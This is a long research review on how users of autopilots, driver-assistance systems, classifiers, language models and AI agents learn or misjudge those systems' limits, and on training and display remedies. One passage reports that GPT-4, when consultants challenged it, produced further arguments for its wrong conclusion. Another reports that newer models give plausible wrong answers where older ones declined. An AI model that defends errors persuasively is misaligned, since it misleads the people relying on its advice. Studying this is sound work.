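Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. In 2019, another driver using Autopilot died in Delray Beach, Florida, when the car went under a crossing truck, and the NTSB came to similar conclusions.

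Investigators could not ask the Williston driver what he expected. He may have believed that the car would stop for a truck, or he may not have been looking. In either case, long stretches of highway without a crossing vehicle would have given him no evidence that crossings were a problem for Autopilot. The road also looked much like one where Autopilot was meant to work.

### Do simulators exaggerate drivers' inattention?

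The most careful road study gives a more reassuring picture of ordinary use. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent partly automated cars to 30 commuters in Utah for six to eight weeks and filmed them. None had used Level 2 automation before, and all had training that included an hour's practice on the road. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told them not to use the automation. Coders then reviewed 297 hours of motorway video, including 124 hours with the automation on.

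The drivers texted more and showed more signs of fatigue, such as yawning and heavy eyelids, with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. However, neither texting nor fatigue differed significantly from the days when they had been told to drive manually. Cooper and colleagues also found that people used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. The researchers think drivers choose automation on easy stretches of road, where they would probably yawn and text more anyway.

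If they are right, studies that simply compare automated with manual stretches of driving will make automation look worse than it is. The comparison with no-automation days is also imperfect, because those days include difficult stretches on which people would normally have driven manually. That should also make automation look somewhat worse, yet the difference in fatigue was too small to detect. With only 30 drivers, the study could have missed a modest effect.

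In the same study, however, warnings became more frequent over the weeks among drivers who received them for neglecting the wheel or the road. Some drivers got more than one a minute and treated them as a nuisance, touching the wheel just to silence them. Phone use also rose over time, whether or not the automation was on. Texting had been unusually rare in the first week, so drivers may just have been getting used to the cameras. Nkusi and colleagues mention four-week field trials with cars from 2017 in which distraction and hands-off driving with the automation on did increase from week to week.

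Cooper and colleagues recorded fatigue and phone use but not how long drivers looked at the road. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports that Morando and colleagues found drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% with the automation on. Gaspar and Carney saw the same tendency in a small study on real roads. Automation may therefore lead drivers to look at the road less without making them more tired or more likely to text.

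Jalal Eddine and colleagues asked whether drivers take in what they see when they look away from the road. Twenty-seven people drove a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, passing billboards with familiar company logos. They looked at more of the billboards when the automation was on, and recognised more of them in a surprise test afterwards. Their attention had apparently moved to the roadside. By contrast, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, suggest that partial automation leaves drivers with less attention to give. They had 20 people listen for certain tones in a simulator and recorded the brain's response to them. The response was weaker with partial automation, even though each drive lasted only five or six minutes. It should have been stronger if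 automation simply freed attention for other things.

These two simulator studies disagree with each other and with the road study. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since a billboard gives drivers something to look at on a dull road, while pressing a button for tones once a second is itself dull. In both simulators, the roads were nearly empty and drivers could not choose when to use the automation. Drivers on a real commute can switch it off in traffic or put the radio on (which Cooper's drivers did more often with the automation on), and they know that a mistake could injure them. The road evidence deserves more weight on how tired or distracted people are in everyday use.

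Video of drivers cannot replace staged failures, however. If a car failed dangerously and without warning once in 1,000 hours, the 124 hours of automated driving that Cooper and colleagues coded would have had only about a 12% chance of including at least one such failure. Video also would not show whether a driver who looks alert expects the car to brake, as the people on the test track did while looking at the obstacle.

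## Users of trained classifiers and language models, 2019–2026

Nobody can write out the rules of a trained classifier, as Javaux could for an autopilot, or list the conditions that suit it, as a carmaker can list suitable roads for its system. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays with and without a tumour. Its developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until it gets most of the examples right. A large language model learns in a similar way to predict the next piece of a text, and its developers then train it further to give helpful answers. The numbers determine everything the system does, but they contain no readable list of conditions for a manual to reprint.

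A classifier may fail on scattered cases that share no feature a person could identify. Such failures cannot be taught in one sentence, as an instructor can teach that the 737's altitude hold button does nothing on the glide slope. The classifier's developers learn about them mainly by testing, much as users do.

A language model's wrong answers can also look just like its right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers to factual questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

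These systems are easier to learn than an autopilot in one respect. Anyone can ask a language model the same question in ten different ways, whereas airline pilots can't practise unusual go-arounds with passengers aboard. Finding out which of the ten answers are right is harder than getting them.

### Learning where a classifier errs

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn when to overrule a classifier. They called the regions where it makes mistakes its error boundary, and tested how three properties affect learning:

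- *Parsimony* is how briefly somebody could describe the errors. "It errs on small red objects" is more parsimonious than a list of unrelated exceptions.
- *Stochasticity* is the extent to which the classifier errs only some of the time on the cases described.
- *Dimensionality* belongs to the task, and is the number of features that each case has.

Online workers played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated classifier called Marvin. On each round a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or check the object independently. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and checking earned nothing.

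Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin was wrong. A worker who knew exactly which objects Marvin got wrong, and checked only those, would earn 3.2 cents a round.

Workers learned more easily when the error boundary was simple and Marvin always erred inside it. Extra features make the boundary harder to learn because they increase the number of possible rules. Suppose each object has several two-valued features, and Marvin errs whenever two of them take particular values. There are 12 possible rules of this kind with three features and 180 with ten. One observed failure eliminates three quarters of the rules in either case, leaving 3 candidates with three features and 45 with ten. If Marvin errs only some of the time inside the boundary, a success no longer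 eliminates the rules that cover that object, so the worker needs more evidence.

The system's errors were easier to learn in the game than they are in most work. Workers found out at once whether Marvin had been right, and the researchers had given it errors that a short phrase could describe. A loan officer who relies on a classifier may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Photographs and essays also don't come with a list of features that people could use to describe the errors. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little research had yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

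The order in which people see a classifier's strengths and weaknesses affects how much they rely on it. Nourani and colleagues tested this with a program that recognised activities in cooking videos, in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021). People who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Both groups eventually saw the same kinds of case, and only the order differed. Someone who starts with easy jobs and gradually moves to harder ones is in the same position as the people who saw the strengths first.

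### Updates that break what users have learned

Once a worker has learned Marvin's error boundary, changing the boundary makes that knowledge misleading. Bansal and his colleagues tested this in a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, by replacing Marvin partway through the game with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. If the new version erred in places where the old one had been right, workers did worse after the update despite its higher accuracy.

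The table uses the game's payoffs to show how large the effect could be. Each row covers 100 rounds, and the worker has learned to check the 20 objects on which the old Marvin erred. In this example, the compatible update corrects 5 of these errors and adds none, while the incompatible update corrects all 20 but adds 15 on other objects.

| Situation | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Earnings |
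|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | 320 cents |
| Compatible update, worker keeps the old rule | 80 | 0 | 320 cents |
| Incompatible update, worker keeps the old rule | 65 | 15 | 20 cents |
| Incompatible update, worker has learned the new rule | 85 | 0 | 340 cents |

The worker in the third row loses nearly everything by continuing to do what worked before. The worker in the last row stays long enough to learn the new boundary and ends up slightly better off, so the damage depends on how quickly people relearn the boundary and how often updates come.

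Bansal and his colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In the example it is 65/80, or about 81%, for the incompatible update and 100% for the compatible one. A developer who compares only the two accuracy figures, 80% and 85%, cannot see this difference. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of the work, found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. The researchers proposed penalising new errors more heavily during training, which can reduce accuracy.

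Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same requests. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks. The drop was therefore weak evidence about how well it could program, but people who were used to pasting the output straight into another program could no longer rely on that routine.

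Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026). All but one used language models. They describe a cycle in which a student runs into a failure, adopts a precaution against it, and finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, until another failure starts the cycle again. They argue that users of language models can't settle into stable habits, as users of most older technologies eventually did, because the models and the rules about their use keep changing.

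The cycle starts only when a student notices a failure. Interviews also cannot establish whether the students' expectations became more accurate with each cycle or only changed.

### When the cases change

A classifier can become less reliable for its user without any update. In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes while the relation between a case and its right answer stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of unusual ones. If unusual cases make up 5% of the work, it is right about 93% of the time. If their share rises to half, it is right 77.5% of the time. The classifier treats each case as before, but a user who keeps the level of trust that suited the old mix now trusts it too much.

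*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which people made decisions with a model's advice, some of them on data like the model's training data and some on data unlike it. People relied on the model more when the data was unlike its training data. Perhaps these cases were also unfamiliar to them, so they trusted their own judgment less. Telling people that the model might perform differently on different data reduced their overreliance. Showing them the distributions of the data and the model's performance did not appear to help.

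In many earlier experiments, people with a model's advice had done worse than the model alone. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan thought this was partly because the experiments used data similar to the model's training data, on which the model performed best and people had little to add. They tested the idea on three tasks, two about predicting defendants' future behaviour and one about guessing people's professions from short biographies.

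People with advice came closer to the model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, partly because the model was less accurate there. The narrower gap is therefore not evidence that people recognised the model's drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues also let participants explore the model's explanations interactively. Participants found the advice more useful, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced existing biases.

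Unlike the previous two studies, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested specialists. It had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. Experience in reading mammograms clearly helped, but all the radiologists had very little experience with the system itself.

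This resembles complacency among people watching gauges, but the radiologists were examining every image. The suggestion apparently influenced what they saw or how they judged it.

### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test a language model on every kind of question before using it, so people see it get something right or wrong and infer what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan called this inference the *human generalization function* in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024).

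Researchers showed people a question and whether a language model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the model would get a second question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. The judgments were consistent enough for a computer model to predict them from the text of the questions. People revised their expectations more after a wrong answer than after a right one. They also tended to think that success on simple questions was weak evidence of success on harder ones.

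Vafa and colleagues then tested various language models on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, including GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones.

Suppose a weak model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, and all its mistakes are on questions that look hard. After seeing a few answers, the user gives it only the 60 easy questions and gets no errors. A stronger model answers 85 correctly, but its 15 mistakes are scattered. The user is impressed by its answers and gives it all 100 questions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model has a net benefit of 70 (85 − 15), compared with 60 for the weaker one. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, the stronger model's net benefit falls to 10 (85 − 75), while the weaker model's stays at 60.

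The result concerns how well a model's errors match people's expectations. It doesn't imply that weaker models are safer in general, because a model that made very few mistakes would do well however people generalised. The experiment is also limited because GPT-4 is now an old model and each participant judged isolated pairs of questions. Someone who uses one model every day might learn its peculiarities, and this experiment could not detect that.

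In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from three families on tasks whose difficulty people had rated. The newer models got more answers right overall, but users could not count on any of them to be right even on the easiest tasks. They were also less likely to avoid a question, and gave plausible wrong answers where older models had given no answer.

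In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, for whom failing an easy task is a bad sign. People therefore lowered their opinion of a system's overall ability too far after it failed at something easy for humans, and raised it too far after it succeeded at something hard for humans. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, people lost trust after answers that were less like what a person would have said, even when those answers were no more informative about the chatbot's quality.

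People can misjudge a language model before they have formed any habits with it. Pilots form their implicit model of an autopilot mostly by flying with it, whereas new chatbot users already have a lifetime of experience judging other people.

### Consultants and a task the model got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment on professionals using a language model for an unsuitable task. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with a short introduction to using it.

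"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (2023) describes an experiment in which one group of consultants did creative and analytical tasks that GPT-4 handled well. Those using it completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it, and human graders rated their work over 40% better. Another group had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet they were given seemed to contain the whole answer, but accompanying interviews included details that changed the conclusion, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it.

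Consultants who had received the introduction did worse on this task than those who had only the model. Graders also rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged the work by its presentation would have been misled along with the consultant.

The researchers chose the second task because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the experiment cannot show how often consultants meet such tasks. Models released since then may well solve it. The experiment also took place in a single sitting, and participants didn't find out during the task that the model had misled them, so they had no chance to learn from their mistakes. It still shows that GPT-4 could do one task and not the other, even though both came from the same kind of work and looked about equally difficult to a consultant.

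*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a 2025 follow-up by Randazzo and colleagues, examined how consultants in the experiment had tried to check GPT-4's answers. When a consultant questioned or contradicted it, GPT-4 often produced further arguments for its original conclusion. Questioning an adviser is a sensible way to test its reasons, but here it could leave the user with more arguments for a wrong answer. The logs come from GPT-4, which is now an old model, and a model trained to concede too readily would cause the opposite problem.

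### Explaining a writing assistant to its users

In a 2026 experiment, people who understood a writing assistant better made more grammatical errors. The experiment bears on whether explanation can make up for missing experience. Rismani and colleagues chose people who had little familiarity with such tools and randomly assigned 24 to each of two videos. One took about four minutes and covered how to use the assistant. The other took about nine and also explained that a language model generates a set of likely continuations and that software filters them before display.

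Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a letter of about 300 words applying for a customer service job. They could press a key to see up to five continuations suggested by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model. The researchers used a second request to the model to add exactly one spelling or grammatical error to two of every five suggestions.

| Measure | Saw how to use it | Also saw how it works |
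|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, per request | 65% | 69% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained an error | 15% | 23% |
| Accepted errors per 300 words | about 2 | about 3 |
| Rating of ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

A grammar checker counted the errors in the finished letters, and the difference between the groups was moderately large and statistically significant. The groups did not differ in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. Raters found no difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people scrutinised it less.

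The evidence for that explanation is weak. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions accepted was not significant. The difference in accepted errors per word was significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple comparisons. The ratings of ease of use did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set for them.

Language may account for part of the result. Two thirds of the first group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the second. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in accepted errors was no longer significant. They reported no such adjustment for the errors in the finished letters, which include mistakes the writers made themselves. The longer video may also have tired people. Five of the 24 who watched it then said that the assistant did not rely on AI, or that they did not know, whereas everyone in the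 other group answered correctly.

Both groups were selective. Two suggestions in five contained an error, so someone choosing at random would have accepted a faulty one about 40% of the time. In interviews, participants in both groups said they had noticed the errors. Some avoided those suggestions, and others accepted and then corrected them.

The experiment is a reason not to assume that explaining how an assistant works makes people better at checking its output. The video described how the assistant produced text, which is little help in spotting a misspelled word. It might have helped more with an error caused by how the assistant works, such as a confident statement about something it had no access to. The participants also learned about the assistant from a video and used it for only minutes, so the result provides little evidence about the mental models people form through long use.

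### An assistant that could not see the data

Students in a data science course encountered that kind of error in spring 2025. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) followed 36 graduate students, from computer scientists to former journalists, who did their homework in Google Colab, an online notebook for writing and running code with Google's Gemini model built in.

Gemini had no access to the data that a student had loaded. If a table had a column called "#total_players", Gemini might write code that referred to "total_players", and the program would stop with an error. Gemini's access also depended on where the student used it. When generating code inside the notebook, it had access to the whole notebook, but in the chat panel at the side it had no access to the results of running code. Nothing in its replies indicated this difference.

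The instructor had explained these limits in a 90-minute demonstration and shown an example of the failure. Many students still assumed that Gemini could see their data. One wrote at the end of the course, "I thought it already has taken the input that is there on the screen."

The researchers recorded the screen of a novice student who hit the error three times, then told Gemini not to use columns that didn't exist. "Perplexity can do that," the student said, referring to another AI service. The student realised that Gemini worked differently only after more than five failures. We can't infer from one person's experience how many failures a typical novice needs.

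The student seems to have thought Gemini was careless with information it had, and more errors of the same kind fit that belief. Asking Gemini to list the columns would have been a better test.

More experienced programmers responded to the same error by looking up the real column name, then either corrected the code or put the name in their request. Across the four main assignments, programming and data science experience predicted higher grades, but self-rated experience with language models did not. With 36 students, the study could have missed a modest benefit from experience with language models. Still, the result fits the idea that familiarity with one assistant doesn't teach people what information another has access to, and that knowledge of the task helps them notice an assistant's mistakes.

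Users who notice a system's failures may still go on to use it more. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with earlier versions of ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. Frustration and having to rewrite requests each predicted that a student would stop using it. Ammari and colleagues think that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT acknowledges and repairs a mistake.

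That is a correlation, and students who challenge an answer may be keener users to begin with. But if the explanation is right, students could come to feel that mistakes get caught and corrected. An apology usually follows a mistake that the student has caught, and mistakes that nobody caught produce no apology and leave no memory.

### Agents that work for long stretches

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a series of steps, such as reading files, running programs and searching the web, with little or no input from the user between steps. This changes how much a person can learn from using it.

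Most obviously, people who use agents have fewer occasions to learn from than people who use chatbots. If an exception comes up once in 500 requests, a person who asks a chatbot 40 questions a day makes 2,400 requests in 60 working days and is over 99% likely to meet it. A person who hands an agent two long jobs a day makes 120 requests in that time and, if the exception is equally rare among those jobs, has about a 21% chance of meeting it. A new version of the model may well arrive before the agent user has learned much about the old one. A long job contains many steps and so may run into more exceptions, but the user may see only the result.

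When a job has many steps, it is harder for users to connect a bad result with its cause. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of a mistake, about 39% of jobs will contain at least one. A user who finds a mistake in the final report has to work out which step it came from. Cleeremans and McClelland's network had trouble with much shorter delays.

Agents can also act on things the user has not thought about. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* give the example of a programmer who keeps passwords in files listed in .gitignore, which keeps them out of a project's shared record. A programmer who thinks the list also stops a coding agent from reading those files may send the passwords to the company that runs the model. This belief naturally extends a rule that works elsewhere, much as Javaux thought pilots stretch rules from one mode to another,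 and the screen may show nothing that contradicts it.

Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used systems with several agents. Many pictured the agents as a team of specialists, with one acting as an engineer, for example, and another as a reviewer. Interviewees reported that one agent's mistake could become the next agent's input, and that agents sometimes got stuck in loops until a person noticed. Some said the systems' behaviour became harder to predict as the number of agents grew.

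Comparing agents to a human team could mislead users. A human reviewer often catches an engineer's mistake because the two have different training and habits. Two agents that run on the same language model may miss the same mistakes, so the reviewer's approval would be weaker evidence that the work is correct than it appears. Naik and colleagues did not test this, and their interviewees were unusually knowledgeable people at a company that sells AI tools.

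One experiment suggests that experience may not teach people even the average effect of AI tools. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and mostly worked alongside the developer, so the slowdown may not apply to present agents. The misjudgment is more relevant here, because a developer who does a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

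Most of the specific claims about agents are still based on interviews and reasoning. People who delegate whole jobs will probably know less about an agent's limits than people who approve each step, but no published experiment seems to have given both groups the same jobs for weeks and then changed a hidden condition without warning. Apparently no one has repeated the 2019 update experiment with agents either, and people might need far longer to relearn what an update has changed in an agent. Testing the reports that groups of agents become less predictable as they grow would require keeping the task the same and varying only the number of agents.

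Such experiments would need an agreed way to find out what people have learned. Sanchez and colleagues point out that researchers now use interviews, drawings, comprehension questions and tests of prediction, which are based on different assumptions about what a mental model is. The sugar factory studies support asking about particular situations. Before an agent starts a job, for example, researchers could ask the user which files it will open, what it will do if one is missing and which parts of the result the user would check.

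## Attempts to make limits noticeable through training, displays and simpler design

Researchers have tried to fill gaps in what users know, get them to check more often, and make the signs of a limit easier to see. Some designers have instead removed the exceptions, so that the user's simple rule is always true. A remedy for one cause may not address another. For example, a reminder to look doesn't help a driver who is already looking at an obstacle and expects the car to brake.

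### Teaching how a device works

If a user's mental model leaves out a condition, the obvious remedy is to explain how the machine works. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested this with a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash or reporting that it could not be done. Two procedures were for normal operation and eight were for faults. Half the people learned them by rote. The others first studied a description of the panel as the controls of a "phaser bank" on the starship Enterprise. In this description, power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and a selector connected one of these to the phasers.

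People who had studied the description learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. This saved them about 13 minutes in total, but the description had taken 19 minutes to learn. Over three tests, the last a week later, the description group followed a correct procedure 80% of the time, versus 67% for the rote group. They were also better at skipping pointless steps, such as trying to fire when a light already showed that the booster had failed.

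How much the description helped depended on the fault. A week later, everyone who had studied it dealt correctly with a failed secondary accumulator, compared with 63% of the rote group. When the phaser bank itself had failed, only 11% of the description group and 21% of the rote group responded correctly, which was not a reliable difference. A light showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the secondary one, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. Kieras and Bovair thought these people had merged several fault procedures into one rule, which was to try the accumulator they were told to use and then the other. Javaux later described pilots applying rules too broadly in much the same way.

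The description contained the fact these people needed, but that fact was hard to learn. All 11 people whose quiz answers survived had at some point misunderstood what the accumulator's light meant. The description also encouraged one kind of mistake, in which people decided that the device could not work and never pressed the firing button. This mistake made up 28% of the errors in the group that had studied the description and 5% in the rote group.

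In a follow-up paper, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that information about a device helps when people can use it to infer the exact steps for operating the device. Information about the device's overall purpose and general principles was not important. This could explain why a video about how a writing assistant works did not help people catch more of its grammatical errors.

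The first experiment shows that an explanation can help people remember exceptions they have been taught, but not that they would recognise an exception nobody had taught them. The second experiment came closer to testing this, because people had to work out the procedures themselves. Those with the description reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time, while the others found the procedures by trial and error. But a wrong attempt on this panel did no harm, whereas a pilot or driver may not get a second attempt.

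### Letting trainees meet failures

Training can also address poor monitoring. In a 2008 study of how thoroughly 24 people checked a fault-diagnosis aid, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey only told some participants that the aid could make mistakes, while others encountered some of its mistakes during practice. Those who had encountered mistakes checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. Similarly, some drivers crashed despite instruction about the car's limits, and drivers reacted sooner to a failure if they had encountered announced limits on earlier drives.

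A companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey suggests that the benefit is specific to the kind of failure. People who had seen the aid miss a fault watched more carefully for faults it might miss, but they were no better at checking the diagnoses it gave. Trainers would therefore have to know which kinds of failure to include, and they can't include a failure caused by a condition nobody has discovered.

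The effect of training may also fade. Suppose a trainee sees 2 wrong diagnoses out of 20 in training, then 500 correct ones at work. If they average their experience, their estimate of the error rate falls from 10% to about 0.4%. They might also need reminders during normal work.

### Planting failures during normal work

Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial. This is meant to counter the tendency to miss rare targets, which Wolfe and colleagues found in newly trained airport screeners in 2013.

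In a 2007 series of laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to find more rare targets, and most failed. What helped was short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback on each answer. For a while afterwards, people found more of the rare targets even without feedback. The experiments also suggested that rarity mainly affects how much evidence people require before reporting a target, more than how well they can tell targets from harmless objects. If so, catching more targets means accepting more false alarms.

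Catching more weapons can mean searching many more harmless bags. If a screener misses 30% of weapons and stops 7% of harmless bags, the standard model of such decisions predicts that lowering the threshold enough to miss only 15% of weapons would raise the share of harmless bags stopped to about 17%. Among 100,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon, the screener would catch 15 more weapons and search about 9,700 more harmless bags. That may be worthwhile at an airport, but a person checking an AI assistant's drafts would soon give up with that many false alarms.

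Planting errors in the machine's own output also makes it look less reliable than it is. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the employer adds one false answer in every 50, users meet errors about 21 times as often as the aid makes them. Unless they learn promptly which errors were planted, they may reasonably stop using a good aid. The kind of planted error matters too. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that when an aid gave many false alarms, people responded less to its alarms and also trusted it less when it gave none. When it missed faults, people seemed to trust it less only when it gave no alarm.

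Doing an automated task by hand for a while can help people notice when the automation fails. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored a set of gauges. During the first 40 minutes, all of them detected few of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures when the automation resumed. Participants who never took over did not improve in this way. The method doesn't require planting errors or giving people false information, but they must be able to do the task themselves.

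### Signalling the rare exception

Javaux proposed a rule for displays based on his theory of what pilots forget. If a condition is nearly always true, or nearly always false, its display should be especially prominent when the exception occurs. He also said that designers should never signal a problem by removing something from the display, as happened on the MD-88 when three letters disappeared.

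A display that shows when a function is unavailable can help when the cues are hard to see or when someone has forgotten the condition. For example, a sign saying "unavailable" could light up beside the 737's altitude hold button whenever the aircraft is following the glide slope. A light that showed "available" at all other times would be on for nearly every press, so pilots would soon stop looking at it and would probably miss it going out.

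Javaux did not test the rule. The 737's red light for a stabiliser out of position shows that a signal can follow the rule's basic idea and still be too easy to miss. The rule also works only if the machine can detect the condition. In the Munich driving experiment, the car that did not react to a barricade still showed its automation as active, so a more prominent display of the same information would have made matters worse.

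### Showing drivers how close the limit is

A warning gives no information until the limit is near. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) presents a display designed so that drivers could also learn from it during ordinary driving. It showed a yellow shape whose position, height and width changed with the gap to the car ahead, the time to a collision and the difference in speed. The shape was a triangle when the driver was closing in on that car and a trapezoid when the car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the system's maximum braking. In rain, the shape faded towards grey as the sensor became less reliable, and froze when the sensor lost the car ahead.

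Twenty-four people drove a simulator, half with the display and half without. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the system could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often in response to these failures. They had no collisions, while the other group had five. In rain, the display had no significant effect on how drivers intervened, possibly because few of them used the cruise control, so there were few failures to respond to.

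Five collisions are not much evidence. Seppelt and Lee calculated a probability of 2.5% for such an uneven split, but if each collision was equally likely to occur in either group, the chance of all five falling in the same group is about 6%. The drivers' interventions, which Seppelt and Lee sorted into eight clusters, are more informative. They associated four of the clusters with traffic. The two safer clusters of these four contained 16 interventions with the display and 6 without it, while the two unsafe ones contained 35 with it and 31 without. The display seems to have added early interventions without reducing late ones.

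The display may simply have shown drivers the gap to the car ahead more clearly, without teaching them anything about the cruise control, because it also helped them keep a steady distance when driving manually. Seppelt and Lee suggested that informing drivers may be better than warning them, but no group in the experiment received warnings. The cruise control could also fail up to 44 times in a 20-minute drive, so the results are weak evidence of how drivers would respond to a first failure after months of good service.

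*Deceleration Meter for Enhancing Driver Situation Awareness and Understanding of Functional Limit* (Itoh, 2008) proposed a meter that shows the hardest braking of the last several seconds. After a fairly sharp stop, the driver can see how close the system came to its limit. Without the meter, a stop that used half of the available braking and one that used nearly all of it might both seem like proof that the system works.

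A newer experiment separated what drivers knew from how they drove. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) had 40 people read a tutorial on the limits of a partly automated car, then drive it in a simulator in three weekly sessions. Half had only a basic display. The other half also had a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as a limit approached, messages about the cause and what to do, sounds, and vibrations in the steering wheel.

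The table shows where the richer interface made a detectable difference. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Situation | Knowing that the system has a limit there | Driving after the system gave up control |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | Better, *d* = 0.60 | No difference |
| Slow traffic | Better, *d* = 0.57 | No difference |
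| Fog | No difference | Better, *d* = 0.65 |
| Missing lane markings | No difference | No difference |

The richer interface improved knowledge in two situations and driving in a third, but did not improve both in any one situation. The effect in fog appeared in the first session, so drivers were probably responding to the signals at the time rather than gradually learning the limit. It is unclear which signal helped, because drivers got all of them at once. The knowledge results are less certain than they appear in the table, because Monsaingeon and colleagues analysed 12 questions separately. Even if the interface made no difference to any of them, two or more would come out significant about 12% of the time.

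An effect size of 0.65 means that a randomly chosen driver with the richer interface would stay closer to the centre of the lane than a randomly chosen driver without it about 68% of the time. In the Munich experiment, meeting announced limits on earlier drives had almost as large an effect on reactions, at 67%, although the tasks were very different. Practice mattered at least as much as the interface, since both groups steered better after the system gave up control in the last session than in the first, with effect sizes of 0.70 in bends and 0.57 where lane markings were missing.

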